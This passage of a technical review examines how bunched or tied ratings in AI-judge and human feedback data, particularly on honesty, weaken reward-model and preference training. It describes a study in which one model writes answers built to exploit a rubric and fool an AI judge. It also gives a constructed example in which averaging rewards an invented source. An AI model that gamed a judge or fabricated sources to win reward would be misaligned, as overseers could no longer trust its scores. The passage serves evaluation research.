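| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

All three judges produced fewer ties on the longer scale, but this was not always an improvement. For Llama, the share of correct orderings rose by 11 points and the share of wrong ones by about 4, which suggests that some of its ties had hidden distinctions it could make. For InternLM, both shares rose by between 17 and 18 points, as we would expect if it had broken its ties at random.

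AI judges don't always bunch their scores at the top. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites several earlier findings that AI judges avoid both extremes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), judges' essay scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 of a level for each level in the human score, and noise of the kind found in a single human rater would have left that figure above 0.50. The spread of scores also depends on the task. Agrawal and Mamidi found that Jev's scores varied only 0.58 times as much as human scores for humour, but 1.10 times as much for the relevance of summaries. These findings would fit together if a judge used a narrow band of marks whose position depended on the judge, the task and the quality of the answers, but this is only a possibility.

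None of these studies measured bunching on a separate honesty or safety scale, so applying their findings to either is an extrapolation. This seems reasonable for honesty, because a judge that fails to separate answers by overall quality is unlikely to do better on honesty, which is harder to see.

### Counting ties and unused marks

The easiest check is to plot the scores for each dimension separately, because an average across dimensions can vary a lot even when every honesty score is a 5. The plot should come with the share of answers that got the top mark, the marks no rater used, and the share of ties.

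The probability that two randomly chosen answers get the same mark is Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of answers that get mark k. If raters use all five marks equally, this probability is 0.20. If they give 90% of answers a 5 and the rest a 4, it is 0.82. Dividing 1 by the probability gives the effective number of marks in use, which is 5 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. For training, it is better to count ties among answers to the same prompt, because those are the answers that an algorithm such as GRPO compares.

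Some ties come from software failures rather than the judge's opinion. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had AI judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Whenever their software could not extract a verdict from the judge's text, it recorded "no preference". With GPT-3.5 as judge, this happened for 0.12% of correctness verdicts but 33.1% of safety verdicts. Someone who looked only at the final scores could have mistaken these failures for evidence that the models were equally safe. Recording unreadable verdicts separately from real ties would prevent this mistake.

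These counts show that scores are bunched, but not whether the answers deserve them. Comparing the scores with careful human ratings can help. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares judge and human ratings of toxicity under twelve combinations of prompt and scale, and reports two kinds of error. Bias is the average signed difference between judge and human, so it measures leniency. Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference, ignoring the sign. A judge that is one mark too generous half the time and one mark too harsh the other half has a bias of zero and a mean absolute error of 1. But both errors will look small if the humans missed the same invented sources as the judge.

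### Planting faults on purpose

A planted failure avoids this problem because the researcher knows about the fault before anyone rates the answer. The mismatched answers in the study by Hosking and colleagues were simple planted failures, and crowdworkers rated them below the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time. This shows that the workers were paying attention, but it is little evidence of their ability to find false statements, which they under-reported in the same study. Almost anyone can spot an answer to the wrong question, so a test with only obvious faults will make a weak rater look good.

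A better test plants faults of graded severity and reports the share caught at each level. Suppose a researcher takes 50 sound answers to medical questions and makes several versions of each, changing one thing at a time. The rater sees the versions separately and in random order, and catches a fault if it gives that version a lower honesty score than the researcher's preset limit. (The numbers are invented.)

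| Version of the answer | Marked down, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 |
| Overstates how certain a real study was | 21 |
| Gives a real study the opposite result | 9 |
| Cites a study that does not exist and bases a dose on it | 14 |

The unchanged versions are needed to show how often the rater marks down sound answers, since a rater that marked everything down would catch every fault. This rater marks down 6% of sound answers, so its 18% catch rate for reversed results is not much better than chance. With 50 answers, the 95% interval around that 18% runs from about 10% to 31%. The rater catches the mildest fault most often, probably because overconfident wording is visible in the text. Its average catch rate of 29% would therefore hide that it misses most of the dangerous answers.

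When a rater misses failures, the upper limit from the rule of three also has to be divided by the catch rate. If this rater reports no failures in 1,000 answers, dividing by its catch rate of 18% raises the upper limit on the true failure rate from 0.3% to 1.7%.

A test with planted faults measures what a rater can catch, but not how often models make such mistakes. The result also depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones, since a clumsy fake citation is easier to spot than a convincing one made up by a model.

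### Do the scores follow severity?

A rater may notice that something is wrong and still use the scale badly, for example by giving a mild insult and a death threat the same mark. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures of this problem. Human raters scored harm from 0 (none) to 4 (complete), so a perfect safety score is 0. The measures compare these scores with yes-or-no judgments of whether an item was unsafe, made either by trained raters with written guidelines or by the rest of the crowd.

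Their first measure, weighted recall area, is the sum over all scores s of P(score < s | safe) × P(score = s | unsafe). This is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe item gets a strictly higher harm score than a randomly chosen safe one. Ties count as zero, so the measure helps detect bunched scores. If a rater gives 0 to every safe item and to 60% of the unsafe ones, the weighted recall area is 0.40. The more familiar area under the ROC curve, which counts a tie as half a success, is 0.70. For a rater who gives every item the same score, the two measures are 0 and 0.50.

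Monotonic precision area, the other measure, tests whether each step up the scale corresponds to a higher share of unsafe items. For each mark, the researchers calculate the share of items given that mark that are unsafe according to the reference. Shares of 20%, 50% and 80% for marks 1, 2 and 3 would show that the steps carry information, while 50% for all three would show that the rater's choice among them carries none. The measure adds up the increases, subtracts for decreases, and divides by the largest possible total.

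Mishra's team applied both measures to ratings of AI-generated images. Measured against the trained raters, groups of Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest monotonic precision, although they separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups. Measured against the rest of the crowd, groups of Black raters scored lowest on both measures. A low score can therefore mean a group sees harm differently from the reference, and the researchers warn against using it to exclude people.

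They also analysed 107,620 online comments rated for toxicity and found that common measures, such as Kendall's rank correlation and the area under the ROC curve, correlated strongly with weighted recall (above 0.7) but hardly at all with monotonic precision (below 0.1). A researcher relying on the common measures could have missed the raters whose middle marks meant nothing.

The study did not test AI judges or honesty. Applying its measures to honesty scores would require a reliable list of which answers are dishonest. Such lists are hard to get, but researchers could make one by planting dishonest answers.

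### Do the criteria explain the verdict?

When a judge scores each criterion separately and also gives an overall verdict, a researcher can check whether the scores explain the verdict. Feuer and colleagues did this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. They fitted a regression that predicted the overall verdict from the scores on the five criteria, then a more flexible one that added squares and products of those scores. They counted any variation in the verdict that the better regression could not explain as a departure from the stated criteria.

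The unexplained share was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. It rose to between 87% and 91% when DeepSeek-R1-32B judged without reasoning first. Some of this may be legitimate, because the judges were instructed to weigh the criteria according to the task, which a single regression cannot fully capture. DeepSeek also produced many unreadable verdicts. Still, it is hard to believe that a judge follows its criteria when they explain so little of its verdicts.

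The halo effect can also produce a small unexplained share, so a small share doesn't prove that a judge is good. If a judge forms a single impression and scores every criterion to match, those scores will predict its verdict almost perfectly. Feuer's team therefore also checked the correlations between criteria, and most were above 0.93. Correctness, safety and style should not correlate that closely across a varied set of answers. When the judges scored the criteria one at a time, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of models stayed much the same.

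This check fails when a dimension is saturated. If every answer gets the same honesty score, honesty cannot explain any of the variation in the verdict, whether the judge weighs it heavily or ignores it. Hosking and colleagues had this problem with harmful content in their regression. A researcher has to add some dishonest answers before the regression can measure honesty's effect on the verdict.

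### Testing the rubric itself

Sometimes a flawed answer gets a high score because the judge is following a bad rubric. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) give the example of a rubric that requires a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. An AI judge using it might give a high score to a fluent reply that promises a customer 60 days to return a laptop when the shop's policy allows 30. To find out how much of such an error comes from the rubric, they keep the judge fixed and change only the rubric.

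PReMISE tests whether the criteria are well written, whether different judges reach similar scores with them, whether they help a judge predict human preferences, and how easily a bad answer can exploit them. For the last test, one AI model reads a criterion and writes an answer designed to score well while violating the criterion's purpose. The judge scores the answer from 0 to 10. Another model, which does not see the score, decides whether the answer violates the purpose. The "verified fool rate" is the share of attempts that score at least 7 and are found to violate the purpose.

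A set of criteria that PReMISE had derived from human preferences had a fool rate of 46.4%. After automatic edits, such as adding clauses on what not to reward, the rate fell to 36.0%, and agreement between judges barely changed. Agreement was a poor guide to the fool rate. Of the six methods of producing rubrics that the researchers compared, the one with the lowest agreement (0.32 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect) also had the lowest fool rate, at 30%. Another had an agreement of 0.56 and a fool rate of 52%.

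These rates depend on the models that play attacker and checker. Three people reviewed the exploits that the checking model had flagged and confirmed 72.7% of them. A stronger attacker might find more exploits. PReMISE is designed for rubrics that try to capture human preferences, and Roy's team say explicitly that it is not meant for safety rules that should override those preferences. We can therefore infer little about a ban on dangerous instructions from a low fool rate for a helpfulness rubric.

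Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, test rubrics without using any answers. They introduced 720 faults into 60 expert-written rubrics, for instance by deleting criteria or making them vague, with each fault affecting a quarter, half or three quarters of the criteria. A simple classifier using measurements of the rubric's content identified the type of fault 75% of the time. An AI judge that read the rubric and named the fault directly was right 57% of the time, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound.

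A further check, for faults that nobody had planted, found that the less important criteria carried more of the points in 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics. If a rubric gives 5% of its points to "cites only real sources", an answer with an invented source can still score 95%, even when the judge catches the invention. An AI model playing expert personas decided which criteria mattered, so a human panel might disagree about some of the 10 rubrics.

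## Which dimensions are bunched at the top in published feedback datasets?

Much of the public feedback data records only which of two answers a rater preferred, so it cannot show a ceiling on any single dimension. Three large datasets, HelpSteer, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback, score each dimension separately. Coherence scores are clearly bunched at the top in HelpSteer2, but nobody rated honesty there. UltraFeedback has honesty scores, and its best models probably scored close to the ceiling on honesty, but the evidence is indirect.

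### Coherence in HelpSteer and HelpSteer2

The chip company Nvidia released both HelpSteer datasets. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on five dimensions, including coherence (consistent and clear expression) and complexity (how much expertise it would take to write the answer). *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same dimensions for 21,362 answers, most of them from stronger models. Each cell in the table gives the HelpSteer figure first, then the HelpSteer2 figure.

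| Dimension | Mean | Standard deviation | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 → 2.87 | 0.98 → 1.27 | – |
| Correctness | 2.84 → 2.96 | 0.99 → 1.27 | 0.85 → 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 → 3.64 | 0.77 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.50 |
| Complexity | 1.44 → 1.70 | 0.82 → 0.70 | 0.24 → 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 → 2.00 | 0.93 → 0.76 | 0.26 → 0.06 |

Neither paper's statistics include the share of top marks, but if every mark was a whole number from 0 to 4, the published mean and standard deviation limit what that share could be. For coherence, it must have been between 39% and 49% in HelpSteer and between 69% and 73% in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness in HelpSteer2, it was between 31% and 54%. Both dimensions have a ceiling effect by the rule health researchers use, which is that more than 15% of scores are the highest possible, but HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores vary about twice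 as much as its coherence scores.

Wang and colleagues conclude that coherence is no longer a challenge for the stronger models, and suggest that the bunched scores are the likely reason coherence became a weaker predictor of helpfulness. The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 in HelpSteer to 0.50 in HelpSteer2, while the standard deviation of coherence fell to 0.84 times its earlier value. As a rough estimate, the range-restriction formula predicts that this smaller spread would lower the correlation from 0.63 to 0.57, so bunching could explain about half of the fall.

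However, the formula was designed for selected samples, and this is a capped scale. If coherence is normally distributed but scores are capped at 4, and the share of answers at the cap rose from about 44% to 71%, the correlation would drop to about 0.53, which would account for roughly three quarters of the fall. But under this model the standard deviation should have shrunk by 38%, and it shrank by only 16%. Neither calculation fits well. Bunching could plausibly account for half of the fall or more, but not obviously for all of it.

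### What else changed between the two datasets

HelpSteer's answers came from a single Nvidia model with 43 billion parameters, and one person rated each answer on its own. For HelpSteer2, about 1,000 people rated answers from Nvidia models of many sizes, from the open model Mixtral and from human writers. At least three people rated each answer, and they saw the two answers to a prompt one after the other. HelpSteer's prompts were business tasks, often with long documents attached, while over 95% of HelpSteer2's prompts came from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. For HelpSteer2, the researchers and their contractor also threw out about half of the ratings, partly to remove raters who kept disagreeing with the others.

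These changes clearly affected the statistics. Range restriction on coherence alone would have lowered the standard deviation of helpfulness slightly, to about 0.92, but it rose to 1.27. Verbosity has no ceiling in HelpSteer2, where its mean is exactly in the middle of the scale. Its correlation with helpfulness still fell by 0.20, more than coherence's did, and the range-restriction formula accounts for less than a quarter of that fall. The other changes could therefore have lowered coherence's correlation with helpfulness too.

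Coherence was less correlated with helpfulness in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, but this doesn't mean that raters cared less about it. Multiplying each correlation by the standard deviation of helpfulness and dividing by that of coherence gives the slope, which is how much helpfulness changes with each extra mark for coherence. The slope rose from 0.81 in HelpSteer to 0.97 in HelpSteer2, so incoherent answers lost slightly more helpfulness. The correlation was lower because HelpSteer2 had fewer incoherent answers and its helpfulness scores varied more for other reasons.

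It is also unclear how much information the bunching removed. In HelpSteer, before the scores became so bunched, Wang and colleagues found that correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness. Correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness), so coherence can have added almost nothing to a prediction that already used correctness. This could be because clear answers also tend to be correct, or because of a halo effect.

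### Low agreement without a ceiling

Raters also agreed poorly about coherence. In the first round of HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Coherence scored 0.17, the lowest of the five dimensions. Complexity was next lowest at 0.29, and helpfulness and correctness were both about 0.47.

A ceiling lowers kappa, but unclear guidelines also contributed. Raters had been unsure, for example, whether an answer should be coherent with earlier turns in the conversation. After the researchers clarified the guidelines and filtered the ratings, kappa for coherence rose to 0.43. Kappa for complexity also ended up at 0.43, although the average complexity rating of 1.70 is far below the top of the scale.

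Scores on the two dimensions also vary the least. Verbosity scores vary a little more and reached a kappa of 0.55, while helpfulness and correctness scores vary the most and reached 0.79. We would expect this pattern if kappa depends on how much scores vary in the sample, and a ceiling is only one of the things that can reduce that variation. But the comparison is confounded because the researchers removed prompts on which raters disagreed strongly about helpfulness. That would have raised agreement on helpfulness, and probably on correctness, more than on the other dimensions.

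Neither dataset included honesty among its five dimensions. The closest was correctness, which covers whether the facts are right and complete, so a confident guess that happens to be right loses no points. HelpSteer2's raters could flag unsafe content but did not score it. The finding that strong models reach the ceiling on coherence therefore applies to honesty only by analogy. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because raters can usually judge coherence correctly from the text alone but may need to check sources before giving a top mark for honesty.

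In *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), people rated the overall quality of their own conversations with a chatbot, and nearly half of the conversations got 5 out of 5. An expert read 50 of these top-rated conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less, though the expert may simply have been stricter than the users. This test takes little effort and would be worth repeating with honesty scores.

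### Honesty and truthfulness in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback is much larger than the HelpSteer datasets, and GPT-4 scored every answer in it for honesty. Cui and colleagues took its prompts from six existing collections, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and FalseQA, whose questions contain false premises. They intended TruthfulQA and FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, to test honesty in particular, because both have reference answers, which make it easier to judge whether an answer's confidence matches its accuracy.

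The researchers also tried to make the answers differ by picking four models at random for each prompt and giving each one a randomly chosen instruction, such as to admit uncertainty or to be as informative as possible. GPT-4 then saw all four answers together and scored them on one dimension at a time, with a reason for each score. Cui and colleagues set up the scoring this way to keep GPT-4's standards consistent. Seeing the answers side by side may also make differences easier to spot, but GPT-4 could still give all four a 5.

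*ActiveUltraFeedback* reproduces the scales for honesty and truthfulness, which are roughly as follows:

| Score | Honesty | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Correct and confident, or precise about its own possible mistakes | No hallucinations |
| 4 | Correct but unsure, or small mistakes with only vague doubts | Slight hallucinations that don't affect the main points |
| 3 | "I don't know", or confident with minor errors | Truthful overall, but partly hallucinated |
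| 2 | Confident with major errors, or unsure and entirely wrong | Nearly half hallucinated |
| 1 | Confident and entirely wrong | Completely unreliable |

Greater factual knowledge raises a model's scores towards the ceiling on both scales. Many prompts, such as a request for a short poem, also require few factual claims, which limits the factual errors a model can make. A correct answer that expresses uncertainty gets only a 4 for honesty, even when the uncertainty is reasonable, so some honest answers score below the ceiling.

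### How many 5s did GPT-4 give?

The UltraFeedback paper has a chart of each model's average score on each dimension, but no figures for the share of 5s or ties in honesty or truthfulness. The individual ratings are public, so a researcher could count the 5s and ties directly, which would be far better than estimating them from averages.

A Stanford website has processed the ratings that Cui and colleagues collected and lists an overall average for each of the 17 models. GPT-4's own answers averaged 4.50. Because the next-highest mark after 5 is 4, at least half of the marks they received must have been 5s, and as many as 87% could have been. These limits cover all the dimensions together, so the share of 5s for honesty alone could lie outside them.

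GPT-4 averaged only 0.015 more than the older GPT-3.5, which averaged 0.34 more than the third-place model. We would expect a gap this small between the top two models near a ceiling. But other explanations are possible, because the models answered different random selections of prompts and GPT-4 scored its own answers.

The weakest models averaged 2.60 and the mean across all 17 was about 3.66, so the dataset as a whole was not saturated. If the researchers drew the four models for each prompt with equal probability, only about 4% of prompts got answers from both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Most groups therefore included weaker models whose answers were easier to tell apart. Cui and colleagues also noticed that Meta's Llama 2 chat models did relatively well on honesty, which they attributed to training on human feedback. The honesty scores therefore varied enough to show at least some differences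 between models.

One of the website's sample prompts shows that an overall score can be a poor measure of honesty. A user asked for a paragraph about "your personal experience" of being on stage. One model wrote a vivid account of its racing heart and scored 5. Another explained that it was an AI and had no such experience, and scored 3. The higher score may be fair, because the user probably wanted creative writing. But someone who trained a model on these scores to make it more honest might instead teach it to invent experiences.

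A later study contains a weak hint of bunching. In *E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs*, Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues (2026) used UltraFeedback's scores to sort answers into acceptable and unacceptable. For helpfulness and instruction-following, they accepted any answer that scored at least 4 on both, but for honesty and truthfulness, they required a 5 on both. They may have set the stricter threshold because 4s and 5s are very common, or because they didn't want to accept even slight hallucinations. They do not report how many answers got each score.

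### Newer models on the same prompts

More recently, *ActiveUltraFeedback* collected answers to UltraFeedback's prompts from 30 newer open models and used Qwen 3 235B to score them on the same four dimensions. When the judge gave whole-number marks, the two answers had the same average across the dimensions in 14.7% of the 60,829 pairs. Averages match only when the answers get the same marks on every dimension or their differences cancel out, so ties on honesty alone were presumably a good deal more common. The paper doesn't report those ties separately.

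*ActiveUltraFeedback* attributes the ties to AI judges' tendency to favour high numbers. The researchers removed all the ties by replacing the judge's written mark with an average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. An answer with a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4 would get 4.9.

It is less clear that using probabilities recovered any hidden differences. With whole marks, the judge gave the answer labelled better the higher score in 75.4% of pairs and the lower score in about 10%. With probabilities, these figures were 76.7% and 23.3%. Almost all of the former ties became disagreements with the label, whereas breaking the ties at random would have split them about evenly. Perhaps the labels for such close pairs were unreliable. Either way, a difference in a judge's decimal scores for two answers is poor evidence that one is better.

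The strongest of the newer models got nearly perfect scores. Pairs of answers chosen at random averaged 4.04 across the four dimensions. With methods that look for the best answers, the average rose to between 4.72 and 4.77, and the two answers in a pair differed by only about 0.2 to 0.3. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2023 averages, because the judge was different and could give fractional scores. But they suggest that scores in a dataset can vary widely overall but very little among its best models.

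Bunched data may still be useful for some purposes. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, divided UltraFeedback's prompts into three groups by whether GPT-4 gave their answers similar high scores, similar low scores or very different scores. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each group and tested it on AlpacaEval, which measures how often GPT-4 or a similar judge prefers a model's answers to a baseline's. The model won 16.3% of the time after training on the group with similar high scores, but only 5.0% after training on the group with very different scores. Training on the entire dataset gave 17.5%.

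That result is surprising, and it conflicts with *ActiveUltraFeedback*, where pairs of two excellent answers produced much smaller improvements than pairs with a large gap. The studies used different models, training methods and ways of choosing data, which might explain the conflict. But similar scores are not identical, and AlpacaEval mainly tests helpfulness, so neither study shows whether a model can learn honesty from answers that all have a 5 for it.

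### Helpful answers that look less safe

Many developers train on a simplified version of UltraFeedback, in which each prompt has one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested what these labels reward. It rescored the answers in 500 random pairs with existing reward models and counted how often the chosen answer scored higher.

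| Scorer | Agreement with UltraFeedback's labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a general reward model | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM, a general reward model | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM's separate safety score | 45.2% |

The Skywork model was not trained on UltraFeedback, so its scores do not simply reproduce the dataset's labels. If the labels were unrelated to safety, a safety scorer should match them about half the time. The safety scorer matched them slightly less often than that (p = 0.033), so the chosen answer was more often the one it scored as less safe. A likely reason is that detailed, cooperative answers tend to be more helpful but also riskier. The labels therefore seem to favour helpfulness where it conflicts with safety, at least as this scorer measures safety.

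This trade-off can occur without any ceiling. Suppose every dimension has a wide spread of scores, and one answer beats another by three marks on helpfulness but loses by one on safety. A simple average would still favour the more helpful answer. Safety was not one of UltraFeedback's four dimensions, so it could not have reached a ceiling there. Honesty was one of the four, but the safety scorer did not measure it.

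To test for a ceiling, the researchers would have to check the original honesty scores for the same 500 pairs. If most pairs were tied at 5, the other dimensions alone would have determined the labels for those pairs. The same 73% agreement with a general reward model could also occur if the honesty scores varied a lot and were usually higher for the more helpful answer.

The size of the safety effect is uncertain too. With 500 pairs, the 95% interval around 45.2% runs from about 41% to just under 50%. Cui and colleagues did not deliberately include conversations about safety, so many of the pairs probably contained two harmless answers. The safety scorer still has to rank one above the other, and that ranking may depend on length or tone.

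### Prompts chosen to produce failures

The safety scorer was trained on BeaverTails, a dataset that Jiaming Ji and colleagues released in 2023. They had Alpaca-7B, a small model with little safety training, respond to questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. Human raters checked about 334,000 question-answer pairs for 14 kinds of harm, such as privacy violations and incitement to violence. An answer counted as safe only if it was free of all 14. The raters labelled more than half of the pairs unsafe.

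If 55% of answers are unsafe, two answers picked at random will have different labels about half the time, the maximum for two labels. In the crowdworker study by Hosking and colleagues, harmful content was so rare that two random outputs would differ less than 2% of the time. A safe/unsafe label is cruder than a five-point scale, so BeaverTails avoids this problem mostly because of its prompts and its weak model.

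A dataset split evenly between safe and unsafe answers can still lack useful comparisons. If half of the questions always led to unsafe answers and the other half never did, all the answers to any one question would have the same label. Ji and colleagues partly dealt with this by also having raters rank answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A rater could then mark one of two unsafe answers as less harmful than the other.

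The high share of unsafe answers in BeaverTails does not show how often a model causes harm in ordinary use, because few users ask such questions. The dataset also barely covers honesty, apart from a category for misinformation about ethics, law and safety. A current model would probably refuse or safely answer most of the prompts, and a dataset built from that model's answers could be almost as bunched at the top as the coherence scores in HelpSteer2.

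## Why does a constant rating teach a model nothing, or the wrong thing?

Training depends on differences between ratings. Developers mostly use ratings to train a reward model that predicts each score, to pick the better of two answers, or to compare several of the policy's answers. If every answer gets a 5 on one dimension, that dimension contributes nothing to any of these uses, and the other dimensions may then reward the policy for a fault that the rater missed.

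### Predicting each score

The HelpSteer2 reward model has five outputs, one for each dimension. Wang and colleagues trained it by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the human scores. Suppose that a reward model ignores the answer and always predicts the same number c. Its average squared error is

E[(s − c)²] = Var(s) + (E[s] − c)²

where s is the human score. The best constant is the mean score, and its error equals the variance. The variance is therefore the most that a reward model can gain by taking the answer into account.

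In HelpSteer2, the variance of the ratings is about 0.42 for coherence and 1.61 for helpfulness. A model that always predicted the mean rating for each of the five dimensions would have a total error of about 4.7. Coherence accounts for 9% of this, while helpfulness and correctness together account for more than two thirds. Some of the variance comes from disagreement between raters, which no model can predict from the answer. Raters agreed less about coherence than about helpfulness, so there is even less to learn about coherence than these figures suggest.

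If every answer gets a 5 for honesty, a reward model can predict 5 for everything, including answers with invented sources, and have no error on honesty. That constant prediction also has no effect on how answers are ranked when it is added to other scores. Wang and colleagues combined their model's predictions into one reward, 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. If the coherence prediction were always 3.64, it would add 1.64 to every reward.

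Rare failures can still produce a fair amount of variance if raters notice them and mark them severely. If 3% of answers get a 1 for honesty and the rest get a 5, the variance is 0.47, slightly more than for coherence in HelpSteer2. If the same 3% get a 4, the variance is only 0.03, even though the share of top marks is the same.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared a reward model trained only on helpfulness with one trained on all five dimensions. On RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers, the first scored 93.0% and the second 92.4%. The ceiling on coherence can't fully explain why the extra dimensions didn't help. Correctness scores vary a lot and didn't help either, probably because they are so similar to the helpfulness scores.

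### Picking a winner by average score

Other developers turn scores into pairs. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, used GPT-4o to rate four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the "chosen" one, and a random answer with a lower average became the "rejected" one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then used these pairs to train the policy to favour chosen answers over rejected ones, without a separate reward model.

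The gap between two averages is a quarter of the sum of the gaps on the four dimensions. A tied dimension adds zero to that sum, so the others choose the winner. Here is a constructed example, in which a user asks for a study that supports some claim:

| Dimension | A: invents a source | B: admits it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5 | 3 |
| Instruction-following | 5 | 4 |
| Honesty | 5 | 5 |
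| Truthfulness | 5 | 5 |
| Average | 5.00 | 4.25 |

A wins, so training on the pair rewards fabrication. The labels "chosen" and "rejected" do not record that the answers tied on honesty. B's average would drop to 3.75 under the honesty scale in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, which gives "I don't know" a 3.

Even if the rater notices the invention, A may still win, because of the averaging rather than the ceiling. With the scores in the table, B wins only if A loses more than three marks across honesty and truthfulness. If the rater treats the invented source as a slight flaw and gives A a 4 on each, A wins by 4.50 to 4.25.

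A model trained on preference pairs learns whatever distinguishes chosen answers from rejected ones. If answers with citations usually win and raters do not check the citations, the labels favor invented sources as much as real ones. Thousands of such pairs might teach the model to fabricate, though a single pair hardly would.

There is still a decent case for averaging. When Cui and colleagues added other public datasets to *UltraFeedback*, their reward model's accuracy rose by 4.2 points with labels based on the separate scores and by 3.1 points with labels based on one overall score. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because GPT-4 saw four answers together when giving the separate scores but only one at a time when giving the overall score.

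*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes an alternative to averaging. If the supplied documents don't contain enough information to answer a legal question, a response that declines to answer always beats one that tries. For other questions, the researchers compare the responses on several dimensions in a fixed order, starting with whether they attempt an answer and whether the documents support it. The first dimension on which the responses differ decides the winner. B would beat A under this method if the question were unanswerable. But the researchers have to know which questions are unanswerable, and discarding ties left them with only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons.

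Discarding ties is common. Wang and colleagues dropped every HelpSteer2 pair with equal helpfulness scores before DPO, which left 7,221 of roughly 10,100 training pairs. Many of the dropped pairs probably contained a usable difference, since in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness, raters who compared the two answers directly consistently preferred one.

A tie also doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were bad. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) reports 11 ties among 481 pairs of answers to safety prompts. In six, both answers were justified refusals, and in one, both complied harmfully. The researchers excluded all 11. Excluding the justified refusals loses little, but excluding the harmful pair means that training does nothing to discourage either answer in it.

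### Comparing answers within a group

In group-relative training, the cancellation is exact. *RuACT* writes the reward of answer i as

Rᵢ = (Σⱼ wⱼeᵢⱼ) / Z

Here eᵢⱼ is 1 if answer i passes criterion j and 0 if it fails, wⱼ is the criterion's weight, and Z is the sum of the positive weights. The advantage is Rᵢ minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a tiny constant ε. If every answer passes the honesty criterion, honesty adds the same amount to every reward and to the mean, so subtracting the mean removes it. Raising the honesty weight increases Z, which shrinks both the rewards' differences from the mean and their standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same apart from the negligible effect of ε.

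Suppose four answers get 1, 1, 0 and 0 for helpfulness, which has a weight of 1, and all four pass honesty. If honesty has a weight of 0, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. If it has a weight of 5, they are 1, 1, 5/6 and 5/6. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 with either weight. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the rater found an invented source in the first answer and failed it on honesty.

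| Honesty weight | Advantages if all pass honesty | Advantages if the first answer fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | −0.58, +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 | −1.69, +0.91, +0.39, +0.39 |

Raising the weight on honesty has no effect on a group in which every answer passes on honesty. The weight matters a lot once the rater catches a failure. With a weight of 1, the invented source lowers the first answer's score no more than being unhelpful lowers the scores of the last two, but a weight of 5 makes it clearly the most heavily penalized fault in the group.

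Some versions of group-relative training don't divide by the standard deviation. In those versions, raising the weight of a saturated criterion weakens the training on the other criteria, at least if the weights are still divided by Z. In the example, the advantages would shrink from ±0.5 to about ±0.08, so the extra weight on honesty would only weaken the training on helpfulness.

The advantages would also be the same if all four answers had failed honesty. *Focal Reward* (2026) proves more generally that adding a constant to every score on a criterion leaves the differences between answers unchanged. A developer therefore can't tell from the differences alone whether a criterion is saturated, and has to keep the original scores to find out.

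### Discarding groups with equal rewards

When all the answers in a group get the same total reward, the group gives no update, and this happens more often as a model improves. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, replaces such groups using a method called dynamic sampling. The policy writes 16 answers to each maths problem, and the software checks them. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, it discards the group and tries another problem, until it has a full batch of 512 problems with mixed results. Without this step, many problems in a batch would contribute nothing, and the update would be smaller and noisier.

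Dynamic sampling, the last of several changes to the system, raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. It saves computation on updates from useless groups, but the policy has to write more answers. *DAPO* reports that training still reached the same performance sooner, while *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) describes the computation needed for the extra answers as substantial. A nearly saturated criterion would require many extra answers. If each answer has a 99% chance of passing and a group has eight answers, only about 8% of groups have mixed results, so the policy would have to write about 13 groups for each one kept.

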